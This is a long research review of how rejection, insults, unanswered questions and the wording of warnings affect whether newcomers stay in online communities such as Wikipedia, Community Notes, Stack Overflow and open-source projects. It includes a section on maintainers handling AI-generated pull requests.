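The comparison around the cutoff is imperfect because the researchers used each note's final score, which includes ratings that arrived after X decided whether to show the note. Reconstructing the score at the moment of that decision would have taken too much computing time. Publication probably brings a note more ratings, so it could change the score the researchers used to sort note authors. They left out notes very close to the cutoff and adjusted for whether X had ever shown a note, but this may not fully solve the problem.

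Refusal on Community Notes is also unusually mild. About 87% of notes have the status "needs more ratings", which leaves the author waiting without a clear rejection. Nobody reverts the author's work or sends a warning. An explicit refusal could have a larger effect.

During a short outage in May 2025, no notes were visible on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Many volunteers kept writing while nobody outside the program could see their work, though some may not have noticed the outage.

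### Scientists who just missed a grant

Better evidence that one rejection can make people leave comes from research careers. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005. These grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Reviewers score each proposal, and the NIH mostly funds those that meet a threshold. Wang and colleagues compared 623 applicants who had just missed the threshold with 561 who had just met it. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten characteristics the researchers checked, including earlier publications and citations.

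A near miss raised an applicant's chance of permanently leaving the NIH system within ten years by 12.6 percentage points. The difference was already 11.2 points in the first year after the decision. Some of those who left may have continued in science with other funding or at a company.

Those who stayed after a near miss later did more influential work than the near winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the near winners' papers. Both groups published about the same number of papers, even though the near-miss group initially had less NIH money.

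This could be a selection effect, because a near miss may have led weaker scientists to leave. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed near winners with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better. A rough calculation also suggests that selection doesn't explain the gap. To raise the near winners' share of highly cited papers from 13.3% to 16.1%, the people removed, roughly an eighth of the group, would need to have written about 17% of its papers without a single highly cited one, which seems unlikely.

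The improvement is still less certain than the departures. The near-miss and near-win groups were comparable at the time of the decision, but those who stayed may not have been. The p-values below 0.001 come from comparing papers, and one scientist can write dozens. When Wang and colleagues used the funding threshold to estimate the effect on individual scientists, the p-values were just under 0.05. Wang and colleagues suggest that failure may teach lessons or make people try harder, but they say their results are no reason to put obstacles in the way of young scientists.

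The study also cannot separate the effect of rejection from the effect of losing the money. A scientist without a grant may have to close a laboratory, whereas a Wikipedia editor can try again the same day. On the other hand, the applicants had years of training and strong reasons to persist, which casual newcomers lack. The 12.6% figure shows that one borderline rejection can end a person's participation, but not how often this happens to volunteers.

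### How large the effect could be

The FlaggedRevs and article-creation studies measure the effects of making newcomers wait. Their results often appear reassuring, but even if waiting does little damage, a community could still lose people when it rejects their work. The best evidence on how rejection affects volunteers comes from the Community Notes study, which has the better design, and the hand-coded Wikipedia regressions, which cover a more typical kind of rejection.

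The two estimates are surprisingly close. On Community Notes, having a note go unpublished multiplied the odds of writing again by about 0.60, if the main estimate is right, compared with 0.61 for a revert in the Wikipedia regressions. The match is partly luck, because the Community Notes interval runs from about 0.18 to 1.16. A figure above 1 would mean that authors whose notes went unpublished were more likely to continue.

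By these estimates, rejection would explain about a third of departures among unpublished first-time authors on Community Notes and about a tenth among reverted good-faith newcomers on Wikipedia. The share is higher on Community Notes because most authors there write again whether or not they are rejected.

Rejection therefore plausibly lowers retention among rejected newcomers by several percentage points, and possibly by 10 percentage points where many would otherwise stay. It may have no effect, but this is less likely, because the hand-coded regressions, the Community Notes estimate and the grant study all suggest harm despite their different weaknesses. None of these studies supports the claim that rejection is the main reason newcomers leave.

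The cutoff studies apply to borderline contributions, which are the ones a community could most easily decide to accept. However, they could badly underestimate the damage from a hostile culture. If newcomers on both sides of a cutoff read the same insults and some in each group leave because of them, comparing the groups will not reveal those departures.

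## Which part of a bad response does the harm: verdict, wording or silence

When a community rejects a newcomer's work, the newcomer usually gets a message about it, and either the decision or the message could make them leave. Researchers can separate the two by comparing rejected newcomers who received different messages. This is fairly easy on Wikipedia, because most warnings come from templates, and changing a template changes every warning that editors send with it.

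### Three versions of the same warning

Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012), in *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, ran such an experiment on people who had just had an edit reverted. For about two weeks in the fall of 2011, the warning template picked one of three messages at random:

- The standard warning informed newcomers that an edit "has been reverted, as it appears to be unconstructive". It told them to practice in the sandbox (a page for test edits), to summarize their edits and to read an introduction to editing.
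- The personal warning with instructions told them to do the same things. But the editor who had made the revert also gave their username, took responsibility for the decision and invited questions.
- The personal warning without instructions left out these tasks and added that "Wikipedia is written by people like you and me."

Editors sent these messages to 4,512 people, of whom 2,451 opened their talk page within a month. Geiger and colleagues analyzed only those 2,451. The comparison is still fair, because every recipient saw the same new-message banner and could not read the wording until they opened the page. But nearly half of the recipients never saw the warning, so better wording could not have kept them.

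According to the paper's abstract, personal messages were "much more successful across a variety of outcome metrics" than the standard message. The results in the paper's tables are more mixed.

The clearest benefit was that newcomers talked to the editor who had reverted them. Compared with the standard warning, the personal warning without instructions led to about 28 more contacts per 100 registered recipients, but about one more per 100 among people without an account, who made up most of the sample. These contacts include complaints as well as questions.

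The personal warning with instructions reduced later article edits by people who had made few edits before. Among registered editors who had received messages before, the model predicts about one fewer edit per person for those with no recent edits. This drop shrinks with each earlier edit and becomes an increase at about four edits. The personal warning without instructions had no detectable effect on people with no recent edits.

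Most of the study's outcomes cover only 72 hours, because people without accounts may get a new internet address. Among people with one recent article edit and no posts on talk pages, the coefficients imply that the following shares kept editing in the short term.

| Recipient | Standard warning | Personal, with instructions | Personal, without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered, first message ever | 44% | 36% | 60% |
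| Registered, had earlier messages | 67% | 49% | 69% |
| No account, first message ever | 27% | 28% | 34% |
| No account, had earlier messages | 50% | 40% | 44% |

The top row is the most relevant to newcomers. A gain of 16 percentage points from rewording a warning would be twice as large as the estimated harm from the revert itself in the hand-coded Wikipedia regressions.

However, this gain combines several imprecise coefficients. The models contain 72 coefficients that compare a personal message with the standard one. If wording made no difference, three or four of them would be significant by chance. Fifteen were significant, so the wording probably affected something, but the two that concern retention (p = 0.033 and p = 0.022) are the weakest of the 15.

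The pattern is also hard to explain by tone. The standard warning and the personal one with instructions set the same tasks, yet registered newcomers were less likely to stay after the friendlier, personal version. A list of tasks may be more annoying from a named person than from a form, or the difference may be due to chance. Geiger and colleagues did not test an impersonal warning without instructions, so they could not separate the effect of tone from that of the tasks. The sentence about "people like you and me" could also have made a difference.

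In the experiment, recipients of the personal messages were no more likely to get another warning, although some Wikipedia editors had worried that gentler warnings would fail to deter bad edits. Almost no one followed the advice to practice in the sandbox (16 of 2,445 people).

Faulkner, Walling and Pinchuk (2012), in *Etiquette in Wikipedia*, tested three further changes to the first warning that registered newcomers received through Huggle: making it shorter, more personal, or both. Editing appeared to fall less after all three than after the standard warning, but the main comparisons had only 26 to 44 people per group. They measured activity over three days because that window often showed the largest effect, which makes a chance difference more likely to look real. The published p-value for the personal warning (0.135) also doesn't match its coefficient and standard error, which would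 give about 0.007. The results favor short, friendly warnings but are too weak to confirm the large gain in the table above.

### Criticism that newcomers can use

Outside warnings, personal messages also seem to do better than generic ones. *Socialization Tactics in Wikipedia and Their Effects* (Choi, Alexander and colleagues, 2010) studied 301 people who had joined one of 12 WikiProjects. These are groups of editors who improve articles on a shared topic, in this case a US state. Newcomers who received more standardized messages in their first month made about 13% fewer edits afterward, while those who received more personal messages made about 7% more. Constructive criticism was associated with about 11% more edits.

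The two kinds of message differed in content as well as tone. The standardized ones were invitations, welcome notices and newsletters, while the personal ones also included praise, help and criticism of particular edits. A newcomer who edits a lot in the first month gives others more to comment on and will probably also edit more in the second month. Choi and colleagues controlled for edits made before joining the project, but not for edits during that first month. Some of the newcomers had edited Wikipedia before and were new only to the project.

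Still, the study suggests that criticism does not have to drive people away. In one of its examples, an editor warns a newcomer about copying text from a source, then explains how to reorder the information, combine several sources and cite them. The newcomer learns what to change and that someone has read their work closely.

An experiment provides better evidence that mild criticism does little harm. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of peer feedback on contribution*, sent Wikipedia editors four kinds of feedback: positive, negative, directive (telling people what to do) and social. According to a summary in *Collaborative struggles and successes*, newcomers who received negative or directive feedback did better on the task it concerned, and their general motivation did not change. Positive and social feedback raised newcomers' general motivation but did not improve their work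 on the task. Experienced editors hardly reacted to any of the feedback.

If these results hold generally, an editor who wants a newcomer to fix an article and then stay should give both criticism and encouragement. The results don't show that harsh criticism is safe, because the negative messages were milder than many that Wikipedia editors send.

Being introduced as a group may also change how newcomers respond to feedback. *Effects of Collective Socialization on Newcomers' Response to Feedback in Online Communities* (Tausczik, Farzan and colleagues, 2018) found this effect in one observational study and two randomized experiments on Wikipedia editing.

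### Insults

Researchers can't ethically insult newcomers at random, so the evidence on insults comes from comparing people who received them with people who did not. The largest such study, *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023), covers 57 million comments on the talk pages of registered users in six languages. A program scored each comment, and the researchers counted it as toxic if the score implied that about 8 in 10 people would call it toxic.

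Smirnov and colleagues counted the days on which each person edited in the 100 days before and the 100 days after receiving a toxic comment. They compared the change with that of similarly active editors who had received an ordinary comment. On English Wikipedia, people lost 1.2 more active days after a toxic comment than after an ordinary one, and the loss was larger after more severe comments. The estimates for the other languages ranged from 0.3 days for Italian to 1.9 for French.

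This comparison does not control for the verdict. Someone insulted on Wikipedia has often been arguing over an article, and may also have lost the argument and had several edits reverted. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider conflict could cause both the insult and the drop in activity. They also seem to have become more cautious about the causal claim. They titled an earlier version *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023), which they softened to "are associated with" in the published paper.

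The difference is larger for newcomers. People who received a toxic comment after their first or second contribution were 1.8 times less likely to continue. On English Wikipedia, 47% of editors stop after one contribution. If the same ratio applies there, the share who continue would fall from 53% to about 29% after a toxic comment.

This figure is probably too high because the researchers matched each toxic comment to the last contribution its recipient had made before it. Suppose two people each make a first edit on Monday, and someone insults both of them on Friday. One had already lost interest by Monday evening, but counts as having left after the insult. The other edited again on Tuesday and Wednesday, so the insult is matched to their third contribution instead of their first. The method therefore tends to match insults to final contributions, even when the insult didn't influence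 the decision to leave.

Vandals inflate the figure further, because they attract angry messages and many would have left or been blocked anyway. The comparison group for this part of the study was all other contributions, including those nobody had commented on, so the comparison doesn't adjust for the quality of the edit.

Editors report that hostility makes them leave. Smirnov and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia editors in which 20% of those who had witnessed harassment stopped contributing for a while and 5% stopped altogether. Insults very likely drive some newcomers away, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how many.

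### A reply compared with silence

Silence is easier to study because whether a newcomer gets an answer depends partly on luck. Wikipedia assigns mentors at random, and some answer nearly everything while others rarely do. Zhou and colleagues studied the first questions that 34,073 newcomers sent to a mentor between 2021 and 2026. About 77% of the newcomers got a reply.

In the two weeks after the reply, newcomers who got an answer were 4.6 percentage points more likely to edit an article than those who didn't. More than half of this gap was a selection effect. Among newcomers who were similar before they asked, the difference was 1.8 points (22.2% versus an estimated 20.3%), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.0.

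The estimated benefit of a reply falls by about half, and is no longer distinguishable from zero, when the two weeks start at the same moment for newcomers who got a reply and those who didn't. But this may understate the benefit. If the two weeks start at the question, they include edits that the reply could not have influenced. Of the answered newcomers who edited in that time, 57% made their first edit before the reply arrived. If the two weeks start 48 hours after the question, newcomers who got a late reply count as unanswered. A reply therefore probably adds one or two percentage points.

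The benefit seems to depend on what the newcomer needed:

| Question to the mentor | Effect of a reply on editing within 14 days | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the newcomer's work | +4.0 pp | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Rules and norms | +3.4 pp | +0.3 to +6.6 |
| Mentions the newcomer's own earlier editing | +3.4 pp | +0.9 to +6.0 |
| How to do something specific | +2.4 pp | +0.7 to +4.1 |
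| Greeting or off-topic message | +0.6 pp | −1.1 to +2.1 |
| What to work on | −1.6 pp | −4.6 to +1.2 |

Most of the differences between rows could be due to chance. Only newcomers who did not know what to work on benefited significantly less than everyone else. An answer removes an obstacle for someone who is already trying to do something, such as add a citation, but someone who asks what to edit may not have a reason to edit at all.

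The additional newcomers who edited after a reply mostly did acceptable work. A reply raised by 1.9 percentage points the share of newcomers who edited and had at least 80% of their edits kept. The share who edited but had fewer than 80% kept did not change.

It is less clear whether a reply makes newcomers stay for long. Among newcomers whom Zhou and colleagues could follow for a year, those who got a reply were 1.5 percentage points more likely to edit at least once in the second half of the year. In the three periods between the first two weeks and the last six months, the differences were also positive but smaller, and could be due to chance.

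Zhou and colleagues also found that more positive wording in mentors' replies was associated with slightly more editing afterward, but the association was no longer significant after they corrected for testing 19 features. Mentors are volunteers who signed up to help, so few of their replies are likely to be hostile, and the study may have had too little variation in tone to detect its effect. In a close reading of 54 cases, 61% of the replies to newcomers who kept editing answered the question directly instead of pointing to a help page, compared with 31% of the replies to those who stopped.

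Reply speed had by far the strongest association, but this may be partly an artifact. Newcomers edit most just after they ask, and only the two weeks after a quick reply include those busy hours. Fast replies would appear to work better even if speed made no difference. Testing whether speed matters would take an experiment, as would testing Mozilla's claim about reviews within 48 hours.

### Newsgroups and Reddit

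Older research on newsgroups (early internet discussion groups) found a larger gap between newcomers who got a reply and those who did not. In *Predicting Continued Participation in Newsgroups*, Joyce and Kraut (2006) followed 2,777 people after their first post in one of six groups. 56% of those who got a reply posted again, compared with 44% of those who did not. Neither the tone of the reply nor whether it answered the newcomer's question made a detectable difference.

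Some of this 12-point gap is probably a selection effect, because people who wrote longer posts were more likely to get a reply and may also have been more committed. In the mentor study, adjusting for such differences removed about 60% of that study's gap. If the same share of the newsgroup gap were due to selection, a reply would have added about 5 points. The 9-point gap between answered and unanswered askers on the Raspberry Pi site might also shrink after such an adjustment.

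Replies could also matter more in a newsgroup than on Wikipedia. People post in a newsgroup to have a discussion, which a newcomer can't do without a reply, while a Wikipedia newcomer whose mentor never answers can still edit.

Klugman (2023), in *Do First Encounters Make or Break New Users?*, tested whether a comment's content matters by studying about 700,000 first posts on Reddit that each received exactly one comment. A model using facts such as the post's score, its length and the delay before the comment predicted with 58.7% accuracy whether the person would post again. Guessing that everyone would leave was right about 53.5% of the time. Adding information about the language raised the model's accuracy to 60.2%.

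Even this small improvement doesn't come entirely from the comments, because the language measures also covered the newcomers' own posts. When Klugman added only words and phrases from comments, accuracy rose 0.8 points to 59.5%. Some of these phrases also have more to do with the newcomer than with how others treated them. Comments that mentioned depression or therapy predicted leaving, probably because people often use temporary accounts to discuss personal problems.

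Rudeness was only weakly associated with leaving. One swear word in a ten-word comment went with about 8% higher odds of leaving, and one angry word with about 9% lower odds. The program could not distinguish anger at the newcomer from anger on the newcomer's behalf. The strongest signs that someone would leave included advertising phrases such as "compare quotes", and a newcomer whose only response is spam has in effect been ignored.

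Votes were more strongly associated with whether newcomers stayed. Ten upvotes on a first post were associated with 22% lower odds of leaving, though people who write popular posts may be more likely to stay anyway. A comment that came after a week was associated with only about 4% higher odds of leaving than an immediate one.

### Ranking the components

The table ranks the components roughly by how much each seems to lower a recipient's chance of staying, but the first two could easily be swapped.

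| Component | Likely effect on the recipient | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Several percentage points, and about 8 for good-faith Wikipedia newcomers in 2006 | Moderate. Different designs point the same way, but the estimates are imprecise. |
| Insults | Possibly more than rejection | Weak on size. The main study overstates the effect on newcomers, though surveys support some harm. |
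| Silence | One or two points for a question to a Wikipedia mentor, perhaps 5 in a discussion group | Fairly good for Wikipedia, weaker elsewhere. |
| Impersonal wording of a civil rejection | Anywhere from nothing to more than 10 points | Weak. The one sizable experiment gave mixed results over a few days. |
| Mild, specific criticism | None detected | Moderate. One experiment and one correlational study agree. |

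Silence ranks third only where it leaves the newcomer's work in place. For a pull request, it amounts to rejection.

The order also changes if the responses are ranked by how many newcomers a community loses in total, because some are much more common than others. In early 2007, Wikipedia editors reverted about 18% of good-faith newcomers in their first session. If each of those reverts lowered the chance of staying by 5 to 8 points, Wikipedia lost about one newcomer in every 100 this way. Mentors leave about a quarter of questions unanswered. If each unanswered question lowers the chance of staying by 1.8 points, Wikipedia would lose about one in every 200 people who ask. Insults are rarer. Smirnov and colleagues treat one recipient for every 100 other editors as realistic, so even a loss of 24 points per recipient would mean losing only about one editor in 400.

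These rough figures come from different groups of newcomers and use different measures of retention. The last one leaves out people put off by insults aimed at others.

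## Whether communities lose people worth keeping

Rejection probably drives away some well-meaning newcomers, but a community may still be better off being strict. Defenders of strict first responses argue that the people who leave would not have contributed much, and that strictness protects quality and saves the few reviewers work.

Protecting quality can justify rejecting bad work, but a project can reject it politely. Harshness protects quality only if it leads people to do better work afterward or drives away those who do poor work.

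### Heavy editors on their first day

*Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made* (Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen, 2009) compared the small group of editors who do most of Wikipedia's work with everyone else. From their first day, the two groups differed significantly in how much they did. Heavy editors started intensely, slowed down a little and then stayed fairly active.

If commitment shows on the first day, most people who make a single edit were never going to become heavy editors, however kindly others treated them. This partly supports the defense of strictness. The Stack Overflow study by Pudipeddi and colleagues also supports it, because what people did before anyone responded to them predicted many of the departures.

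But the finding does not show that early treatment is harmless to committed newcomers, because Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen classified people by what they eventually did. Suppose 200 people join who could become heavy editors, and reverts drive 100 of them away in the first week. Those 100 never make enough edits to count as heavy editors, so the study places them in the comparison group, among a far larger number of casual visitors. The other 100 still stand out from their first day. The study would have found much the same pattern whether Wikipedia had lost half of its potential heavy editors or none.

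First-day activity can also depend on how others respond, since a newcomer who gives up after a quick revert will make fewer edits that day.

Future heavy editors may be more likely to have an early edit rejected, because they make more edits. If others revert 5% of edits at random, someone who makes one edit has a 5% chance of being reverted, while someone who makes ten has about a 40% chance of being reverted at least once. Heavy editors' work lasts longer than other people's, which reduces this risk but may not remove it. Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen suggested that sites tailor newcomers' first experience to keep more of them and make use of their early energy.

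### Commenters after a downvote

A large study of news sites found that harsh feedback neither improved people's work nor made them leave. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) analyzed 42 million comments on CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. They paired people who had similar numbers of earlier comments, similar shares of upvotes, and a new comment of similar quality, as estimated by a program, but who got very different votes on the new comment. The researchers then looked at each person's next three comments.

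People whose comments were badly received went on to write worse ones. In a separate matched comparison, people posted about 30% more often than before if their comments were received badly, about 20% more often if they were received well, and about 15% less often if they got no feedback. Downvoted commenters were more likely to stay than upvoted ones, and people who got no feedback were the most likely to leave. The researchers suggested that ignoring bad behavior might work better than punishing it.

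The drop in quality was small, and some of it could be regression to the mean. Cheng and colleagues judged quality with a program that predicted a comment's share of upvotes from its words, and its predictions correlated only weakly with the real votes (0.22). If a weak writer and a good writer produce comments that the program rates equally, the weak writer is more likely to get downvotes and to do worse next time. Matching people on their past upvotes reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

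The cutoff for "badly received" also varied by site, because the label covered the quarter of each site's comments with the lowest share of upvotes, among those with at least ten votes. The cutoff was 73% upvotes on CNN but 96% on Breitbart, so a Breitbart commenter could count as punished even when 19 out of 20 voters had liked the comment.

Even so, the results contrast with those for reverted Wikipedia editors, who became less active but seemed to do better work if they stayed. Regression to the mean may explain part of the apparent improvement on Wikipedia as well, but the two settings also differ.

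Prior experience probably matters most. The matched CNN commenters had written about 600 earlier comments on average, so most of the evidence comes from people who were already in the habit of commenting. On Wikipedia, reverts reduced activity for longer among newcomers than among experienced editors. A newcomer whose first comment gets 15 downvotes might leave, even if a regular would come back to argue.

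A revert removes the editor's work, while a downvoted comment usually stays visible and its author can reply to critics immediately. Someone who came to argue may post more because the audience is angry.

Finally, a revert often comes with a short reason or a link to a rule, which the editor can learn from, while a vote comes with no explanation of what was wrong. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, mild criticism helped newcomers but hardly affected experienced editors, which is consistent with both the difference in experience and the difference in explanation.

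The data cover every commenter from the day they joined, so researchers could test the role of experience by repeating the comparison for people's first few comments. Until then, the news-site results are good reason to doubt that downvotes discipline regulars, but weak evidence about newcomers.

### Poor questions and departing experts

Even if harshness does not improve anyone's work, it may save reviewers' time. Many Stack Overflow regulars believed that poor contributions were wearing down the people who answered questions. Srba and Bielikova (2016) investigated this because more questions were going without a good answer and more users were leaving. The regulars blamed "help vampires", beginners, and "reputation collectors", who post quick answers to easy questions to earn points. Srba and Bielikova concluded that their data on the site's content and users supported this view.

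The share of users who posted at least a question and an answer a month on average fell from 15% to 5%, according to Motherboard, but it could have fallen without any active user leaving. If 1,500 of 10,000 users are active, and another 20,000 people join to ask one question each, the same 1,500 are now 5% of the total.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a site that loses its experts will leave more questions unanswered. Dull, repetitive questions plausibly drive experts away, but these figures don't show how many left for that reason.

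### The flood of AI-generated code

In open source, reviewers' workload has increased sharply since AI tools made it easy to generate a pull request. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the data query system DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of people opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

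In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) explains that he used to give every contributor a proper review, because anyone who had learned the programming language, the software and the project's procedures had shown commitment and deserved some in return. He gave new contributors priority because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment in the community. He no longer sees a pull request as evidence of commitment. One account opened 12 in under three hours, and when he comments on a contributor's code, the reply often looks like unedited AI output. He now plans to focus on people who use the software.

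*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared activity in 294 widely used projects in 2025 with a projection from the trends of 2023 and 2024. Contributors opened 6.8% more pull requests than projected, or about 520 more a week. Among people who contributed to a project only once, the share of pull requests merged was 18% lower than projected, which implies a fall from roughly 50% to 41%.

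These one-time contributors accounted for only about 25 of the 520 additional pull requests a week. The rest came from people who had contributed at least twice. This group includes both trusted regulars and people who send several AI-generated changes in quick succession. The study had no data on who had used AI, and other changes in 2025 could have affected the figures.

The interviews and messages that Afroz and colleagues collected suggest that the flood of AI-generated work is exhausting maintainers and mentors. One mentor had enjoyed correcting beginners' mistakes because they showed a real effort to learn, but now felt like unpaid labor for robots. Some Python groups withdrew from a mentoring program for a year because of burnout. According to *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026), the organizers of a quantum software hackathon report that maintainers there now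 spend time checking AI-generated work that they would otherwise spend on mentoring.

Reports of security flaws have also become harder to handle. In January 2026, the widely used data-transfer program curl stopped paying for them, after the share that were valid had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

### Genuine newcomers among the rejected

Maintainers now have a stronger case for rejecting work quickly, but they also have more trouble recognizing the people they would want to keep. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labeled as "slop", or worthless AI output. They found 1,786, of which 97.9% were closed without being merged, half of these within about six hours. Maintainers did 90% of the closing, and bots and the submitters did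 the rest.

Maintainers gave no reason for about a quarter of the pull requests. For another 117, their only reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and for 82 it was something about the author's profile, such as a new account. Genuine newcomers often have new accounts too, and they may write clumsy code or misunderstand the project. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may have mistaken some inexperienced people's work for AI output.

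Only 4.1% of authors protested, which the researchers find partly reassuring. But newcomers accused of submitting slop may well leave without arguing, so the low rate doesn't measure how many accusations were wrong.

The labels appeared in only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two of those accounted for 42% of the cases. The true number is higher, since many maintainers reject such work without using the word "slop". Even so, most open-source projects may still be receiving newcomers much as before.

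Projects under high pressure have started to restrict who can submit code. In 2026 GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved people. It later added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) presents this limit as a way to manage volume. DataFusion's limit is three, which should hardly affect genuine newcomers because they are unlikely to have four changes ready at once.

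Other restrictions keep newcomers out regardless of the quality of their work. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes five projects that have restricted outside contributions while their own maintainers use AI to write code. The web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex accepts them by invitation only. Ghostty, a program for typing commands, requires a maintainer to vouch for each first-time contributor. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside code.

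These projects still want bug reports and ideas, but a maintainer who understands a problem can now often have an AI agent write the fix in less time than it takes to review a stranger's version. A newcomer's code may therefore be of little use to the project even when it is good. A project that turns the newcomer away still loses someone who might have learned and later become a maintainer. Robles and German warn that this loss may take years to show, and that maintainers who choose whom to admit may favor people like themselves.

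Newcomers may already have been having less success before the worst of the flood. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 popular projects, 30 of which label some tasks as suitable for beginners. Maintainers merged 61.9% of newcomers' pull requests for these tasks in the year to June 2023, 48.5% in the following year and 42.2% in the year to June 2025. From January 2024 they also labeled a smaller share of all reported issues as suitable for beginners, about 0.6% instead of 0.9%. Newcomers continued to attempt about 27% of the labeled tasks.

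AI may have contributed to both declines. The video downloader yt-dlp labeled far fewer beginner tasks after introducing spam protection. The game engine Godot labeled none for 17 months, during which it changed its contribution rules to reduce spam. But Hoshikawa and colleagues treat these cases as anecdotal. The merge rate may have fallen because maintainers had become less patient with genuine newcomers, or because more of the "newcomers" were submitting unchecked AI output. The study cannot separate these explanations.

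AI tools could also help some people contribute who otherwise could not. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that projects had modestly more active contributors after adopting AI tools, though the increase was not consistent across groups of projects. None of these studies measured whether genuine newcomers stayed after a project introduced restrictions, so the size of the loss is unknown.

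### How many future core contributors would justify the effort

Whether a community should spend more time on rejected newcomers depends heavily on how many of them would have become major contributors. Suppose a project rejects 1,000 good-faith newcomers and the rejections drive away 80 of them, in line with the 8-point estimate from Wikipedia. Replying more carefully would take reviewers an extra hour per newcomer, or 1,000 hours in total, and would keep all 80. An ordinary contributor later does five hours of useful work, and a major contributor does 500.

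| Share of the 80 who would become major contributors | Hours of work gained | Gain after subtracting 1,000 hours of reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | −600 |
| 1% | 796 | −204 |
| 2% | 1,192 | +192 |
| 5% | 2,380 | +1,380 |

The careful replies are worth the time if the share is above about 1.5%, or roughly one person among the 80. Nobody knows whether the share is that high. The hand-coded Wikipedia sample from early 2007 included only 14 reverted good-faith newcomers, far too few to distinguish 1% from 2%.

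The required share also depends on the other assumptions. If careful replies kept only half of the 80, it would be about 4%. If three-quarters of the 1,000 pull requests were unchecked AI output that reviewers couldn't tell apart from the rest, reviewers would still spend 1,000 hours but keep only 20 people, and the required share would be about 9%. So a reviewer might be right to stop answering every newcomer carefully in 2026, even if it made sense to do so in 2020.

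The time a careful reply takes matters just as much. If each reply took 20 minutes instead of an hour, and the project could still recognize genuine newcomers, the replies would be worth writing even if none of the 80 became a major contributor.

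## What happened when communities changed how they greet newcomers

The estimated benefit of careful replies assumed that they would have kept every newcomer whom rejection drove away. Communities have tried many ways of treating newcomers better that take less effort, and several tested them on tens of thousands of people. Most of these changes had no detectable effect on retention, but a few seem to have raised it by several percentage points.

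### Telling reviewers that someone is new

In an early experiment, reported in *NICE*, Halfaker, Song and colleagues (2011) changed the page Wikipedia editors use to undo someone else's edit. One version showed a warning when the editor was about to revert someone with fewer than 100 edits. Another had a box for writing to the reverted person without leaving the page, and a third had both. The control version only thanked editors for taking part.

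Editors had to install the software themselves, and the researchers assigned them a version at random. After two months, the researchers began giving editors the combined version and studied it for another three months. Only 26 editors used the software enough to count, and together they reverted 487 people whose later activity the researchers could measure.

Newcomers whose reverter saw only the warning were 20 percentage points less likely than the control group to cut back substantially on editing articles in the next month. When the reverter saw both the warning and the message box, the difference was 13 points and not significant at the usual threshold. The message box alone did not change newcomers' overall activity, but it increased the likelihood of a substantial drop in the quality of their edits by 33 points.

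The 20-point difference comes from 34 newcomers in the warning group and 56 in the control group. Treating each newcomer as an independent case gives a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 40 points. The true uncertainty is greater because the study randomized editors rather than the newcomers they reverted. If the 26 editors were split evenly, each version had only six or seven, so one unusually kind editor could account for much of the difference. The study also excluded anyone who had registered less than three days before the revert, and it measured activity rather than retention.

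Stack Overflow and the rest of the Stack Exchange network tried a similar idea on a much larger scale. On August 22, 2018, four months after admitting that many people found Stack Overflow hostile, the company began labeling new contributors' posts. The label appeared for one week after a person's first post and encouraged other users to be considerate.

Santos, Burghardt and colleagues (2020), in *Can Badges Foster a More Welcoming Culture on Q&A Boards?*, compared newcomers before and after the change. They counted people as retained if they posted again between three days and three months after their first question. They started at three days to exclude people who came back only to follow up on that question.

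In the first month after Stack Overflow introduced the label, retention fell by 0.9%, but it had fallen by a similar amount at the same time in 2017, when there was no label. A longer comparison covered the five months before and after the change and used the previous year to adjust for trends. Among 562,357 new users, the label made no detectable difference to retention (+0.13%, p = 0.72), which continued its long decline.

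The label changed how regulars commented, but only slightly and briefly. In the first month, the share of first questions with at least one negative comment fell by 1.1%, whereas there was no such fall in 2017. After five months the effect had almost disappeared, and Santos and colleagues suggest that regulars had got used to the label. On five smaller sites in the network, including those for travel and English usage, negative comments initially fell by 5% to 11%, but these reductions did not last either. Only one site, for software engineering, had a short-term rise in retention.

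The label hardly made comments kinder, so this result doesn't show that kinder comments fail to keep newcomers. If a negative comment made a newcomer 10 percentage points less likely to return, sparing one newcomer in 100 such a comment would raise overall retention by only 0.1 points, too little for the study to detect.

A prompt on the German bargain-hunting site mydealz changed behavior much more. Members post discounts they find, and others vote and comment on them. Users told researchers that regulars were quick to attack beginners who got a price comparison wrong. In October 2016 the site began showing a notice above the comment box on each member's first deal. It said the poster was new and asked readers to "help out by posting tips or just thank them for their deal."

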